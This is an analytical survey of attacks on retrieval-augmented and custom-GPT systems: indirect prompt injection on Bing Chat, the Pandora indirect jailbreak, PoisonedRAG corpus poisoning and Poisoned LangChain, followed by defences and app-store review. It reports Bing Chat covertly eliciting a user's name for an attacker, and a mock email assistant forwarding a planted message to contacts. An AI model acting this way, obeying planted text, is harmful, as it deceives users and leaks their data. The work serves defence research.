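In separate tests, the planted instructions made Bing Chat promote a fake gift card, misreport search results, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and avoid the *New York Times* as a source. In another, it tried to get the user's real name and pass it to the attacker through a link. The instructions for that test were only to "persuade the user without raising suspicion", and the model came up with its own approach, asking about the user's plans and job before it offered the link. The team also built a mock email assistant, which forwarded a planted message to everyone in the user's address book.

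Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection on a real product in 2023, but they reported no success rate to compare with Pandora's 34.8% on GPT-4. They explained that a rate would be hard to define in a conversation, where the result depends on what the user asks and how convincing the model remains over several turns.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how well an outsider's attack works. The attacker picks a question and the false answer they want the system to give, then adds a few texts to the collection the system searches, for example by editing Wikipedia. The attacker can't read the rest of the collection or query the model. In the paper's main example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook of Apple.

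For *M* target questions, the attacker chooses a set of planted texts, Γ, to maximise

**(1/*M*) × Σ 1[answer(*Qᵢ*, top-*k* passages from *D* ∪ Γ) = *Rᵢ*].**

Here *D* is the genuine collection, *Rᵢ* is the false answer chosen for question *Qᵢ*, and the bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. To succeed, a planted text has to rank among the top *k* passages for its question and lead the model to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one that made it similar to the question and one that stated the false answer as ordinary information.

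With five planted texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 factual questions, both with Google's PaLM 2 and with GPT-4. An automatic check counted any response that contained the false answer as a success. When the researchers read GPT-4's responses themselves, its rate fell to 92%.

The PoisonedRAG texts contained claims but no commands. For comparison, the team planted direct instructions to give the false answer, which worked on 62% of the questions with PaLM 2. Part of the gap came from the search, which returned 96% of the PoisonedRAG texts but only 73% of the instructions. On another set of questions, where the search returned nearly all of both, they worked about equally well, with success rates of 99% for the PoisonedRAG texts and 93% for the instructions. A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented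 Generation* (2025), needs only one planted text per question.

Pandora's files and PoisonedRAG's texts both looked like reference material. But PoisonedRAG's questions, such as who runs OpenAI, are ones a model has no reason to refuse, while a jailbreak tries to get answers the model would normally withhold. PoisonedRAG itself describes jailbreaking as an attack with a different goal.

### The indirect jailbreak on other models

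Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned LangChain*, used poisoned documents to get prohibited content from six models, five from Chinese companies and one from Meta. They connected the models to the documents with LangChain, a toolkit for building RAG systems. They disguised the prohibited material, linked it to trigger words that might come up in everyday questions, and wrote built-in instructions for the model to retrieve the matching text and expand on it.

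Their paper appeared in June 2024 and describes itself as the first to propose an "indirect jailbreak". Pandora had used the term in February, but Wang and colleagues do not cite it. Averaged over the six models, they reported these success rates:

| Category | Plain question | Poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour | 15.39% | 88.56% |
| Misuse of chemicals | 12.33% | 79.04% |
| Illegal discrimination | 6.03% | 82.69% |

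The rates are higher than Pandora's, but the test may have been easier. The planted texts included instructions to repeat them, so a successful answer could be little more than a copy of the planted text. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they judged the answers. Neither their paper nor Pandora tests another jailbreak for comparison.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile with the method. Ten items tested in 20 rounds would make 200 attempts per model and category, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but most are not. Alibaba's Qwen-14B has a rate of 0.19% for plain questions about chemicals, which would require more than 500 attempts. Meta's Llama 2 has a rate of 57.14% for the same questions, although An and colleagues found that the chat version gave unsafe answers to only 0.3% of harmful questions without documents. Wang and colleagues may have used a version without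 safety training, or a looser standard.

On dangerous behaviour, the attack worked 98.5% of the time on iFlytek's Xinghuo 3.5 and 71.5% on Llama 2. Wang and colleagues suspect weaker models could not decode the disguised text. Pandora, by contrast, succeeded less often on the stronger model. A more capable model may be better both at recognising harmful requests and at reading disguised text, so greater capability doesn't reliably help attackers or defenders.

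### Who attacks whom

The four attacks assign the same roles to different people:

| Attack | Who writes the system's instructions | Who plants the text | Who asks the question | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandora | The builder | The builder | The builder, or another user who wants the prohibited answer | Mostly people outside the conversation |
| Indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat | Microsoft | An outsider | An ordinary user | That user, and sometimes their contacts |
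| PoisonedRAG | The system's operator | An outsider, or a dishonest insider | An ordinary user | The misled user, and the operator's reputation |
| Poisoned LangChain | The attacker | The attacker | An unsuspecting user, in the scenario the paper describes | That user |

In the Bing Chat attack, the planted instructions conflict with those of Microsoft and the user, and the attacker succeeds if the model follows the planted ones. In Pandora, the builder's instructions, the builder's files and the user's question all call for the same answer. Only OpenAI's rules forbid it, so "indirect jailbreak" is the better name.

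Control over the instructions and files doesn't by itself make an attack a jailbreak. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) describes builders who publish a custom GPT that looks helpful and use it against the people who open it. Poisoned LangChain describes a similar hypothetical scenario, in which someone happens to use a trigger word and receives harmful advice. However, the researchers ran all their experiments on a system they controlled and left poisoning other people's document collections to future work.

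If its builder gave it an innocent description, a Pandora GPT could also be a malicious assistant that harms strangers who open it by mistake. The label "indirect jailbreak" fits the use that Deng and colleagues tested, in which the user deliberately asks a prohibited question.

Deng and colleagues do not discuss how their use of "indirect" relates to indirect prompt injection. For prompt injection, they cite a 2023 paper that the six of them wrote with three others. They do not cite Greshake and colleagues, whose work appeared about a year before Pandora.

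### The case for a single category

Other researchers group these attacks together. An and colleagues list Pandora, PoisonedRAG and the Bing Chat work as examples of corpus poisoning, in which harmful documents lead to unsafe outputs. *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, classes PoisonedRAG and indirect prompt injection as retrieval corruption. This grouping is useful to engineers who have to secure a retrieval system, because all of these attacks enter through the documents.

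Greshake and colleagues also observed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but that such a prompt worked when the model read it on a web page. Pandora's experiment did not include this comparison. The observation supports Deng and colleagues' claim about filters only weakly, because it concerns a different company's product and was reported without counts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning separately by the attacker's goal and the attacker's capabilities. Pandora's goal was what NIST calls "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. NIST uses "resource control" for the ability to change documents or web pages that a model reads while running, and links this ability to indirect prompt injection. By these definitions, Pandora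 has the goal of a jailbreak and the means of an indirect prompt injection. PoisonedRAG uses the same means, but its goal is closer to what NIST calls an integrity violation, in which the system fails at its intended job and serves the attacker instead.

Under NIST's definitions, an "indirect jailbreak" would be a contradiction, because NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, one in which the attacker is the system's main user. That definition suits someone who types a jailbreak into a finished product, but it fits custom GPTs poorly because the attacker may also have designed the application. NIST describes a designer's instructions as more trusted than a user's, but in Pandora the designer's instructions are part of the attack.

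### Defences against outsiders and builders

The roles in the table matter most for defence. Suppose an outsider edits the bicycle shop's manual to include a line telling the assistant to promise every customer a refund. A developer can train the model to treat retrieved text as information and take instructions only from the shop and the customer. If the training works, the model ignores the line and still uses the rest of the manual.

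The same training helps much less against Pandora, because the builder's own instructions tell the GPT to consult the files and extend what they contain. A model that correctly tracks the source of every sentence can still produce the prohibited answer. It has to refuse based on the content, regardless of who asked for it or where the text came from. The safety training in SafeSearch aimed for this and nearly eliminated harmful answers from one small model.

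Ignoring instructions in retrieved documents wouldn't stop PoisonedRAG either, because its texts only make false claims. Zou and colleagues tested two defences, paraphrasing and a check for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and found both insufficient. Protection against false claims depends more on who can edit the document collection and whether the system compares independent sources.

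A filter could remove instructions from documents before the main model reads them, but Greshake and colleagues point out that a capable model used as the filter might itself obey those instructions. A simpler model that does not follow instructions would be less prone to this, but it might miss disguised instructions.

When the builder is the attacker, the provider can check the files at upload. The check has to consider a file's purpose as well as its words. A document on how thieves defeat bicycle locks could belong to a lock maker, a police trainer or a thief, and the builder's instructions may be the only way to tell which. Pandora also edits its text to get past filters, so a check that searches for forbidden words would be easy to evade.

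The provider can also check the model's answers. This check can be used whether the prohibited content came from a file, the builder's instructions or the model's own training. Bing Chat had a check of this kind in 2023. According to Greshake and colleagues, it deleted a clearly prohibited answer partway through, even though the planted prompt had already got past the filter on user messages. But the attack continued, because the model kept to its planted role in later replies.

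Output checks have to cover more than text. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) examined attacks that misuse a GPT's tools and counted an attack on the image generator as successful if the picture mainly showed violence. A check for prohibited content is nearly useless against PoisonedRAG, because a false statement about who runs a company breaks no content rule.

### How well review of published GPTs worked

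OpenAI reviews custom GPTs with automated systems, human reviewers and reports from users. Shen, Shen and colleagues checked the results independently in *GPTRACKER*. They collected 755,297 GPTs from the GPT Store between March and October 2024 and identified 2,051, about 0.27%, that broke OpenAI's rules.

That figure is best read as a minimum. The researchers searched for violations in names, descriptions and sample questions, because outsiders cannot see a builder's instructions. They recorded the types of files each GPT had, but not the contents. A Pandora GPT with a harmless description would not have been among the 2,051. Shen and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024). *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* reports that a manual review of 1,000 GPTs found eight misused ones. That rate, 0.8%, is about three times the later one, though the two teams used different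 samples and may have applied different standards.

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 of the GPTs to OpenAI. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. OpenAI could evidently remove GPTs quickly once they were reported, but these had stayed in the store until then despite its own review. Five builders recreated their GPTs after OpenAI removed them.

About 80% of the misused GPTs used no tools. Those that called an outside service were more likely to answer inappropriate questions, and their answer rate for illegal activity was 22.81% higher on average. This result is consistent with the idea behind Pandora, since an outside service adds text to the model's input much as a knowledge file does. But the text may not have caused the difference, because builders who connect a service may also write more effective instructions.

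Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, studied 786,036 assistants from six stores, including OpenAI's, and warned that builders might upload harmful knowledge files. They found 15,996 assistants that generated harmful content. Over five months, 5,462 assistants disappeared, but the researchers attributed only 132 of the removals to likely policy violations. That number is small compared with the number of harmful assistants they found, which suggests weak enforcement, although some of the content they classed as harmful may have been allowed under a particular store's rules.

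They also found 45,690 GPTs with knowledge files in the GPT Store alone, with 192,714 files in total. Human reviewers could not read that many files, so to check them a provider would need software to select the suspicious ones.

*GPT in Sheep's Clothing* is more optimistic about review. It reports that simple checks were very effective at detecting malicious GPTs, and suggests that users could help keep such GPTs out of the store, as they do with Android apps. Relying on users is reasonable when a GPT steals from them, because they have good reason to report it. But the users of a Pandora GPT get the answers they wanted and have little reason to complain. To find one, a reviewer would have to ask it prohibited questions, or read its instructions and files, which OpenAI is much better placed to do than outside researchers.
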